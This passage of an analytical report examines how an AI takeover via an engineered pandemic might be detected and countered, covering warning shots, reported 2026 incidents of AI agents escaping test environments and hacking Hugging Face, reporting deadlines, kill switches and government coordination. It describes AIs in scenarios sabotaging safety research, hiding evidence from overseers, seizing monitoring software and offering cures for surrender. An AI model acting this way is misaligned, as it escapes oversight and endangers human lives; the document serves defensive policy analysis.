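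Warning also depends on how suspicious the preparations look to someone who sees them. In *AI 2027*, everyone can see the robot factories, but companies have ordinary reasons to build robots. People would probably notice U3's preparations later than the factories, but its remote camps full of AI chips, weapons and protective suits would be far more incriminating because nobody has an ordinary reason to build them.

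An AI that attacks early is also weaker, and some rival AIs may still be loyal to people. A takeover that leaves survivors may therefore take away years of warning but let people do more in the weeks after the release. Whether this helps them depends on how they would have used the extra years. An early attack hurts a society that would have installed air filters and investigated its AI systems in that time. But the society in *AI 2027* uses those years to hand over its army to AI, so it might have done better against an AI that struck in 2027.

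### Whom people ask once they have been warned

A warning is of little use to people who ask the attacking AI how to respond. In *AI 2027*, most officials with access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours every day. It understands what sort of evidence would make its overseers stop the project and makes sure none appears. In Shulman's scenario, AIs take over the software that monitors them, and he told Patel that this software is the critical thing to watch.

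In response, Buterin proposed giving people a second AI that is loyal to them. He thought it might be enough to start with those who make important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers, many of whom already consult more than one AI. But the scenario has no such AI, and Kokotajlo added that American leaders would be right not to trust an adviser built in China.

Kokotajlo's own scenario suggests that a much weaker adviser can still be useful. Agent-3, an older AI, discovers that when it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some safety research. This would be expected if Agent-4 had been sabotaging that research and the noise disrupted the sabotage. Agent-3 therefore found a reason to stop using Agent-4, even though it could never have beaten Agent-4 in a contest.

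People then fail to act on the finding. A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October 2027, and Congress issues subpoenas. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits demanding a pause. The committee still votes to keep using Agent-4. China later offers large concessions for a treaty, but the president turns the offer down because the United States is winning. By 2028 people mock those who gave the warning, because the disaster has not happened yet.

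This is fiction, but the reasoning is familiar. In 2023 Shulman expected governments to have to choose between scientists who disagreed about the danger. An official who cared mainly about outpacing other countries might promote whichever expert said not to worry.

### Whether weaker AIs would try first and fail

In writing about AI risk, a "warning shot" is an event that reveals a danger while people can still act on it. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term more narrowly, for a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential catastrophe. If weak AIs attempted takeovers and failed, these early attacks would give people the warning they would miss if the AIs prepared more quietly.

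Many early writers on AI safety expected no failed takeover attempts that would serve as a warning. If a hostile AI learns to hide its intentions and judge its chances before it is able to win, it will wait, and its first attempt will probably succeed. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

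In the LessWrong discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, one side argued that very few AIs would be clever enough to frighten people yet too stupid to succeed. Another participant asked whether the same was true of humans. It isn't, since people attempt coups that fail. But most human plotters can't expect to become far more intelligent by waiting a few years, so their failures may be weak evidence about what a patient AI would do.

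However, waiting is risky for an AI. *Can the AI afford to wait* argues that further training might replace an AI's goal with a different one. That would be a catastrophe for the AI, even if its developers didn't care which of two unintelligible goals it had, so it might try to seize power before it was ready. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that an AI can be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, so it could easily overestimate its chances.

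The AIs most likely to attack early are those that overestimate their chances the most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 AI systems has a 10 percent chance of taking over and will attack only if it thinks the chance is above 50 percent. If all of them judge correctly, none attacks. If five wrongly believe their chance is 60 percent, those five attack, one after another. When people ignore every failure, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is:

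1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

If people stop the remaining systems after the first failure, the chance is 10 percent. On these numbers, acting on the first warning prevents about three-quarters of the risk, but it can't prevent the risk from the first attempt.

A failed takeover by disease would also be a terrible way to learn of the danger, because it could kill hundreds of millions of people before the AI lost. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a severe pandemic could leave society too busy to govern AI while hardly slowing the companies that develop it. The post lists several conditions for a useful warning, including that the event comes in time, that people blame AI for it, and that they respond by wanting to restrain AI. A pandemic would be shocking enough, but the post argues that people probably would not blame AI and would want its help in fighting the disease. The Sable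 story is an extreme example of people turning to AI for that help.

COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent. The post estimates that it caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to make the next pandemic less harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares note that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research, even though a laboratory accident was a possible cause of the pandemic. They think the political quarrel over the virus's origin may have made a ban harder.

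They suggest that after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease, companies might say they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. They also allow that a modest AI disaster could instead lead to a ban on superintelligence, if enough people in government had the proposal ready beforehand. Similarly, the United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to.

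### The AI agents that escaped in 2026

AI agents left their test environments several times in 2026. None of them was attempting a takeover, so these incidents are better evidence of how people treat warnings than of whether weak AIs would attempt one.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company went to the police before it knew whose agent it was (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking ability and worked out that Hugging Face held the answers (TechTarget, *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*).

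Hugging Face recognised the attack and analysed it largely with its own AI tools, much as Buterin would recommend. Even so, the public learned who was responsible only after OpenAI came forward. A hostile AI would not confess within days, as a company might after an embarrassing mistake, unless it had something to gain.

The warning had some effect. Members of Congress quickly introduced a "kill-switch" bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their autonomous systems. In late August OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot to the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said he would support much stronger regulation if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In September he called for the whole industry to slow down, citing the Hugging Face incident as one reason. His change of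 position is a small but real example of a warning having the effect hoped for in *Preparing for a warning shot*.

OpenAI had also improved its security, but not enough. On 20 September, another agent in training got out while trying to identify the author of a blog post. It sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. According to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI's monitoring system detected the escape after about 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it then continued for about two and a half hours.

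OpenAI's recognition delay was therefore about 18 minutes, and most of the lost time came afterwards. The same happened with COVID-19, when many governments waited weeks after WHO's alarm. OpenAI also found that reviewers had misread some earlier alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it requested, the reviewers inferred that it had not reached the internet, although its requests had gone out.

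OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, its second pause according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, asked at the time whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick fix and restart. OpenAI identified the route that the agent had used, blocked it in two independent ways and decided not to resume training that model. It has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). That is much faster than the earlier two and a half hours, but it excludes any time that passes before somebody gives the order.

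Yudkowsky and Soares would probably consider this an incomplete answer. They contrast AI companies with NASA, which traced the Apollo 1 fire to its likely causes and then built spacecraft that reached the Moon. OpenAI could trace a gap in its network in much the same way. Tracing why a model looks for a way out is harder, and OpenAI planned to start a new training run with additional alignment measures and tests.

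An older case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. In the earlier example, the outbreak that doubled every five days took slightly less than those 84 days to infect 1 percent of humanity. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody falls ill when an agent reads a file, and Australian officials said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. But an AI's preparations for an attack would also make nobody ill, and investigators would have to find them in the same sort of records. OpenAI has since notified dozens of other organisations about agents that got around their security or affected their systems in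 other unwanted ways, and expects its review to take months.

Regulators have moved more slowly than OpenAI. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also disclosed escapes, how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The report came four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, a large part of the time the pandemic in Clymer's scenario takes to kill 97 percent of humanity.

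A formal investigation is meant to be careful, and the Commission could presumably act faster in an emergency. Its limited legal authority may be a bigger obstacle. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and that the exemption covers the testing in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission has the least power over AI systems at the stage when a failed first attempt is most likely to show up.

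## What governments could do during such an attack

A government facing an engineered disease has to decide who is behind it, whom to tell, whether to shut down AI systems and how to answer any demands. Arrangements already exist for most of these decisions, but nearly all the arrangements assume a human enemy or an accident, and several take longer than the attack would. In the hypothetical attack of 10 April, governments have 61 days, from 1 May to 1 July, to do all of this.

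### Working out who is responsible

Finding out who caused an outbreak falls mainly under the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975 that bans states from making or keeping biological weapons. The International Health Regulations do not help governments with this. The convention has only a small support office in Geneva, whereas the chemical weapons treaty has an organisation with its own inspectors.

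Article V of the convention commits members to consult one another about any problem with the treaty. A procedure they agreed in 1991 lets any member demand a formal meeting, which should take place within 60 days. A government that asked on 1 May might get its meeting on 30 June, the day before governments collapse in this scenario. Members have held only two such meetings, and neither settled the accusation that prompted it. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and in 2022 Russia accused it of military biological work in Ukraine.

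Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a member that believes another has broken the treaty complain to the UN Security Council, which can order an investigation. Russia requested one in October 2022, but the Council rejected the request on 2 November, with two members in favour, three against and ten abstaining. Any of the five permanent members can also veto an investigation, and they include the United States and China, where the most capable AI systems run.

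A complaint under Article VI has to accuse another member state, so a government could not file one against an AI. It could argue that the country hosting the AI had violated Article IV, which requires members to prevent anyone on their territory from making biological weapons. But a public accusation could make that country less willing to share its computer records, which the government would need more than any other country's.

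The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism avoids some of these problems. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, and the Security Council does not have to vote. The Secretary-General then assembles a team from experts and laboratories nominated in advance by governments. Nobody has yet used the mechanism for a biological attack, but its investigation of chemical weapons in Syria in 2013 shows roughly how fast it can work. Syria asked for a team on 20 March, and arguments over access kept the inspectors out of Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, a large attack took place near the city. The inspectors reported on it 26 days afterwards and confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible.

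Investigators can evidently work within 61 days if a country lets them in. In a worldwide outbreak, they could start in whichever country was most willing to admit them. They would probably confirm that the disease was artificial, which governments may already know, but not establish who made it.

National police and intelligence agencies would have to work out who was responsible for the attack, and their record is mixed. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon poisoned 751 people with salmonella. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers, and the authorities learned the truth about a year later, after the group's leader accused his own followers. When letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, some officials suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. The FBI took almost seven years to name an American army scientist, who died before he could stand trial.

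Human proxies make an AI even harder to identify, because the evidence leads first to people who may not know who they were working for. In the crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker was a key need because the right international response depended on it. A government would want to deter a foreign state that was attacking it, but would need that state's help if the attacker were an AI operating from the state's data centres.

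Blaming the wrong country for the outbreak could be worse than failing to identify the attacker. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack with other weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. An AI can also forge evidence against a state, as U3 does before the outbreak in Clymer's story. A government that retaliated whenever it was 60 percent sure would hit an innocent country four times in ten, and might destroy laboratories that were close to a treatment.

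Governments can delay retaliation without worsening the outbreak, but they cannot safely delay public health measures. If an outbreak doubles every five days, waiting a week to close schools or distribute masks lets it grow 2.6-fold. The strongest argument for retaliating quickly is that the forces able to strike may soon be too ill to do so. That is a good reason to protect the crews and keep investigating, but only a weak reason to choose a target early.

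### Calling Beijing

The United States and China would have to talk early, since each would be an obvious suspect to the other. Their military hotline has not been reliable. Beijing suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have made little use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China also did not respond to American calls after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, gives this as an example of the decline in crisis communication.

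After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication and to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Under an earlier proposal, described in Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, each side could warn the other about rogue AI anywhere in the world and explain any autonomous action that might look like an attack. A disease attack would require both kinds of message.

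Neither arrangement seemed ready by late November. American and Chinese officers held their first working meeting on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November, but the military memorandum was moving slowly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to a Russian news report (Церковный, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the AI channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19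 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but the American government had not yet published its own account.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the channel still needs both governments to require AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought one likely trigger for using it was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm.

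Triolo's trigger would be much more useful than Chan's against a disease, because an AI harms nobody while it prepares an attack, and an alert that waits for harm would come only when people started falling ill. But Triolo's low threshold would produce many alerts about minor, embarrassing accidents, and each government would worry about what its alerts revealed to a competitor. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

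Commentators disagree about how ambitious these talks should be. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former American official, for agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries. It objects that the proposal treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. Triolo wants a mechanism for managing crises. Limits on development might do more to prevent an attack, but a crisis channel is much easier to agree on and would be worth having even if the limits failed.

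### Making sure the message is real

Governments would need to be able to tell who is speaking on a crisis line, as well as keep the line working. Steins warns that convincing fake audio or video of a leader could trigger a military response, and cites a fake of the mayor of Kyiv that European officials spoke to by video call. He proposes that each device check the sender's fingerprint, iris or voice, and that governments agree on preset codes for important messages such as "No launch detected". Of the three checks, he rates voice recognition as the easiest to misuse and iris scans as the most secure.

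An AI that has broken into a device could defeat its biometric check by replaying a stored scan. A simpler device would be harder to break into. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) has proposed CATALINK, a hotline that would supplement existing ones. It is designed for "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible and open-source technology that every government could inspect. Steins would add a network of radio and satellite links that keeps working without the internet.

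Washington and Beijing could also authenticate their messages with sealed lists of random numbers, using each number once. They could deliver the lists through their embassies in each other's capitals, as Washington and Moscow did with the tapes for encrypting typed messages on their 1963 hotline. An impostor would have one chance in 10 billion of guessing a ten-digit number. The lists would have to stay on paper, off any network, and a few people would have to guard them in places that the disease might reach.

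A code can authenticate a message's sender but can't show that the message is true, because a president may sincerely believe intelligence that an AI has forged. Officials would need to exchange warnings along with evidence, such as patient samples, shipping records and the logs of suspected AI systems, and have people on each side examine that evidence without help from those systems. The habit of answering messages may be the hardest thing to create in a crisis. American and Russian risk-reduction centres have exchanged messages every day, which Steins recommends as a model because people are more likely to use a channel they already know works.

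### How fast AI companies must report

A government has to learn about a rogue AI before it can warn anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets different deadlines for different kinds of incident. The table shows how much an outbreak would grow before each deadline if nothing slowed it.

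| Rule | Deadline | Growth if cases double every 5 days | Growth if cases double every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 1.15× | 1.3× |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| IHR, assessing and notifying an emergency | 3 days | 1.5× | 2× |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2× | 3.2× |
| EU code, a death | 10 days | 4× | 10× |
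| SB 53, other critical incidents | 15 days | 8× | 32× |

The 24-hour deadline is fast enough to be useful, but only if the company recognises the danger. If its engineers find that an AI has escaped but do not know that it is preparing a disease, they may reasonably choose the 15-day deadline. SB 53 also counts most losses of control as critical only if someone is hurt, although it makes an exception for models that deceive their developers in ways that clearly increase catastrophic risk. The EU code's five-day rule is better suited to early warning because it covers an AI that copies itself out of a company's computers, even if no one has been harmed.

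All of these legal deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had entered the Australian health portal. An outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about 1,800-fold in that time, so a shorter legal deadline would save much less time than better monitoring.

No one is responsible for deciding what a report of an AI incident means for the rest of the world. For a disease, WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who would do the same for an AI incident, and who would speak to the public while false messages filled their feeds. China's emergency plan of February 2025 does list AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic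 AI Risk* (2025).

### Stopping the AI

Somani, Friedman and colleagues studied how governments should prepare for an AI that its operators can no longer control. Their RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025), found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks were inconsistent about when to escalate a problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for EU rules, may define catastrophic risk differently from the company's other main framework. Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, better tracking of computing resources and regular exercises. They warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

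Companies can now stop their own systems quickly. OpenAI's central halt system takes 35 seconds, and its strongest models continually test the containment around its training. But somebody has to give the order first. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, noted that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had roamed the internet for four days, about 10,000 times as long as the halt takes. The halt system also works only on OpenAI's own computers, so it could not reach a copy that had moved to rented servers or to a base like U3's. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

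A government could order a partial shutdown that removes every large AI system's access to the internet and to laboratory equipment but leaves the models running. OpenAI did something similar immediately after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused some uses of frontier models in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code. OpenAI said that meeting higher security standards for this research had caused great cost and delay, and it did not have to do this during a pandemic.

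Governments have much worse options against an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Nobody knows how well this would work, since ordinary buildings provide some shielding. In his rough example, covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. To other nuclear powers, this would look like the start of a nuclear attack. The pulses would also wreck the power supply that hospitals and vaccine factories depend on.

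Turning off the internet would slow a rogue AI's spread but not remove it, and people would have to coordinate their response offline. The network has no central switch, and a clever AI might find routes that were still open. Vermeer also considered releasing simpler AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or use up its computing power, but those programs remain speculative and could get out of control. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing the situation was most important.

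His pessimism does not fully apply to an AI that attacks early. He assumed an AI that had spread across the world and could survive without human maintainers. He also left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thought would probably be better wherever the targets were known. Sable and U3 both still depend on people when they release their diseases. Large parts of Sable run in ordinary commercial data centres, which governments could shut down if they knew that Sable was the enemy. Cutting the grid supply would not be enough, because the data centres have backup generators. Somebody would also have to go in and turn off the machines, or stop the fuel deliveries.

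### When patients depend on the system under suspicion

The decision becomes much harder if the same AI designs people's medicines, as Sable does. Let p be the chance that the AI really is the attacker, w the chance that a shutdown would stop it, L the number of people it would otherwise go on to kill and C the number who would die for lack of its treatments. A shutdown saves lives on average when

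p × w × L > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker would kill 2 billion more people and that losing the treatments in a shutdown would kill 50 million. If a shutdown were certain to work, a government should order one whenever it put the probability that the AI was the attacker above 2.5 percent. If a shutdown had only a 25 percent chance of working, the threshold would rise to 10 percent. If officials then waited a year, and by that time 500 million people needed the treatments to stay alive, a shutdown with the same 25 percent chance would not be justified on these numbers even if officials were certain that the AI was the attacker.

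This is the best argument for deciding early and for reducing C in advance. Hospitals could keep older AI models on computers with no outside connection, along with printed treatment instructions. Governments could pay a second company to develop treatments with a different AI, so that fewer people would die if the first were switched off. An older model would be less capable, but in *AI 2027* the outdated Agent-3 finds evidence against Agent-4.

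Governments could also compromise by isolating the suspected AI. Doctors would carry data in and treatment designs out, and the AI could not send instructions to anyone else. A hostile AI might still design poor treatments, so laboratories that did not use it would have to test them, and some patients could die before the tests were finished. If the treatments suddenly got worse after the AI lost its internet connection, investigators would have the evidence of hostility they had lacked.

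### Refusing a separate deal

If an AI offers a cure in return for surrender, it gains most when governments answer it one at a time. Each government then fears that its neighbours will accept and leave it to face the disease and a stronger enemy alone. Governments could try to prevent this by promising in advance that none will surrender without the others. No treaty now in force contains such a promise about AI.

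Allies have made similar promises in wartime, with uneven results. Britain, France and Russia agreed in September 1914 not to make peace separately, but Russia made a separate peace in March 1918, after a revolution. Britain and France made the same promise on 28 March 1940, and France signed an armistice with Germany 86 days later. The 26 governments that signed the Declaration by United Nations in January 1942 also ruled out a separate peace, and the major signatories kept their word until the end of the war. By then, unlike France in June 1940, most of them were either out of Germany's reach or receiving a great deal of help from the others.

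A bare promise would therefore probably fail in the countries that the AI hit hardest. A promise of help would be stronger, because more people would survive if their government refused to surrender. If only lives count, surrender makes sense when the AI is more likely to keep its word than a citizen is to survive a refusal. For example, surrender makes sense for a country that expects 25 percent of its people to survive without help and sees a 30 percent chance that the AI is honest, but not if allies can raise survival to 60 percent with masks, food and treatments.

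Governments would also have to agree on what happens to a country that breaks the promise. In Clymer's story, the United States and China fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities after Russia surrenders. Threatening this in advance might deter some governments, but carrying out the threat would mostly kill people who had no say in the decision. Allies could instead agree to stop sharing military information with a country that surrenders but continue treating its citizens. They could also let any member accept samples of the cure for testing, as long as it shared them and gave up no weapons or territory. The AI might refuse those terms, but governments could infer something from its refusal about how much it needed them to surrender.

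Promising not to make a deal with the AI has serious drawbacks. If the AI's cure works and nobody else can make one, a government that keeps its promise may condemn most of its people to death. Leaders know this, and the AI would too, so it could doubt that they would keep their word. It could also get around a promise made by national governments by negotiating directly with provinces or army units. The promise is most believable when countries have a realistic prospect of making their own treatment.

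### Vaccines, power stations and ministries

Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome became public, which was fast by earlier standards. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, has since promoted a target of 100 days, which governments and companies have not yet met in a pandemic. A 100-day effort that began on 1 May would end on 9 August, more than five weeks after governments collapsed in the invented attack.

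A vaccine can arrive in time only if other measures slow the disease first. If infections doubled every five days, 1,000 infections would pass a billion after 100 days. If masks, cleaner air and people staying at home stretched the doubling time to ten days, the total would be about a million. These measures need no advanced AI, and governments can buy the equipment beforehand. Reusable respirators for 10 million essential workers, at $40 each, would cost $400 million, a small sum for a rich country.

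Independent vaccine production also requires factories that can run without a suspected AI. They need offline copies of recipes and control software, staff who know how to use them, and tests that people can carry out without the AI. Research on several types of vaccine would help too, since nobody knows in advance which will work. The United States cut back on such research in August 2025, when its health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The first COVID-19 vaccine that Britain authorised was an mRNA vaccine.

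Governments designed many of their continuity plans for a nuclear strike or a terrorist attack. American federal agencies are supposed to resume their essential functions within 12 hours and sustain them for at least 30 days. Thirty days is too short for every scenario except *AI 2027*, in which almost nobody would be left to carry out the plan. Moving leaders to a shared bunker also makes less sense in a pandemic, since one infected official could expose everyone else. Small teams that had quarantined before entering separate shelters would be safer, with a legal line of succession that did not depend on every team surviving.

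Governments could protect essential workers from infection by housing them where they work. This happened on a small scale during COVID-19, when the operator of New York State's electricity grid asked in March 2020 for volunteers to live at its control centres, and about three dozen did. A longer emergency would require the same for water, food, telephones and medicine. Workers' families would also need somewhere to live, because few people would stay at a control desk for months while their children were in danger. Keeping the power on protects patients, soldiers and vaccine factories, but it also keeps the AI's data centres running unless somebody can disconnect them separately.

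### Whether any of this would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think a government still deciding whom to call after the pathogen is released has already lost, because a superintelligence would have foreseen every plan described in public. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes losses of control that people could reverse only at extreme cost from those they could not reverse at all. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI could attack, which also has to be done before the incident.

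Others think the response itself is worth improving. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) argues that because the dangers of advanced AI are so uncertain, policymakers should focus on awareness and fast response. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that defences able to stop a superintelligence during an attack would work whoever had built it, including a hostile state, a criminal or a company trying to seize power. The post describes success as doubtful but argues that the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

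How much preparation would help depends on the attacker. None of these measures would help much against Consensus-1, which already commands the armies. They might have decided the outcome against U3, because governments in that story have about a month in which U3 is short of robots, factories and reliable allies. During that month they have no target to strike, no treatment and no agreement on how to answer the offer, though they could have worked on all three before anyone fell ill.
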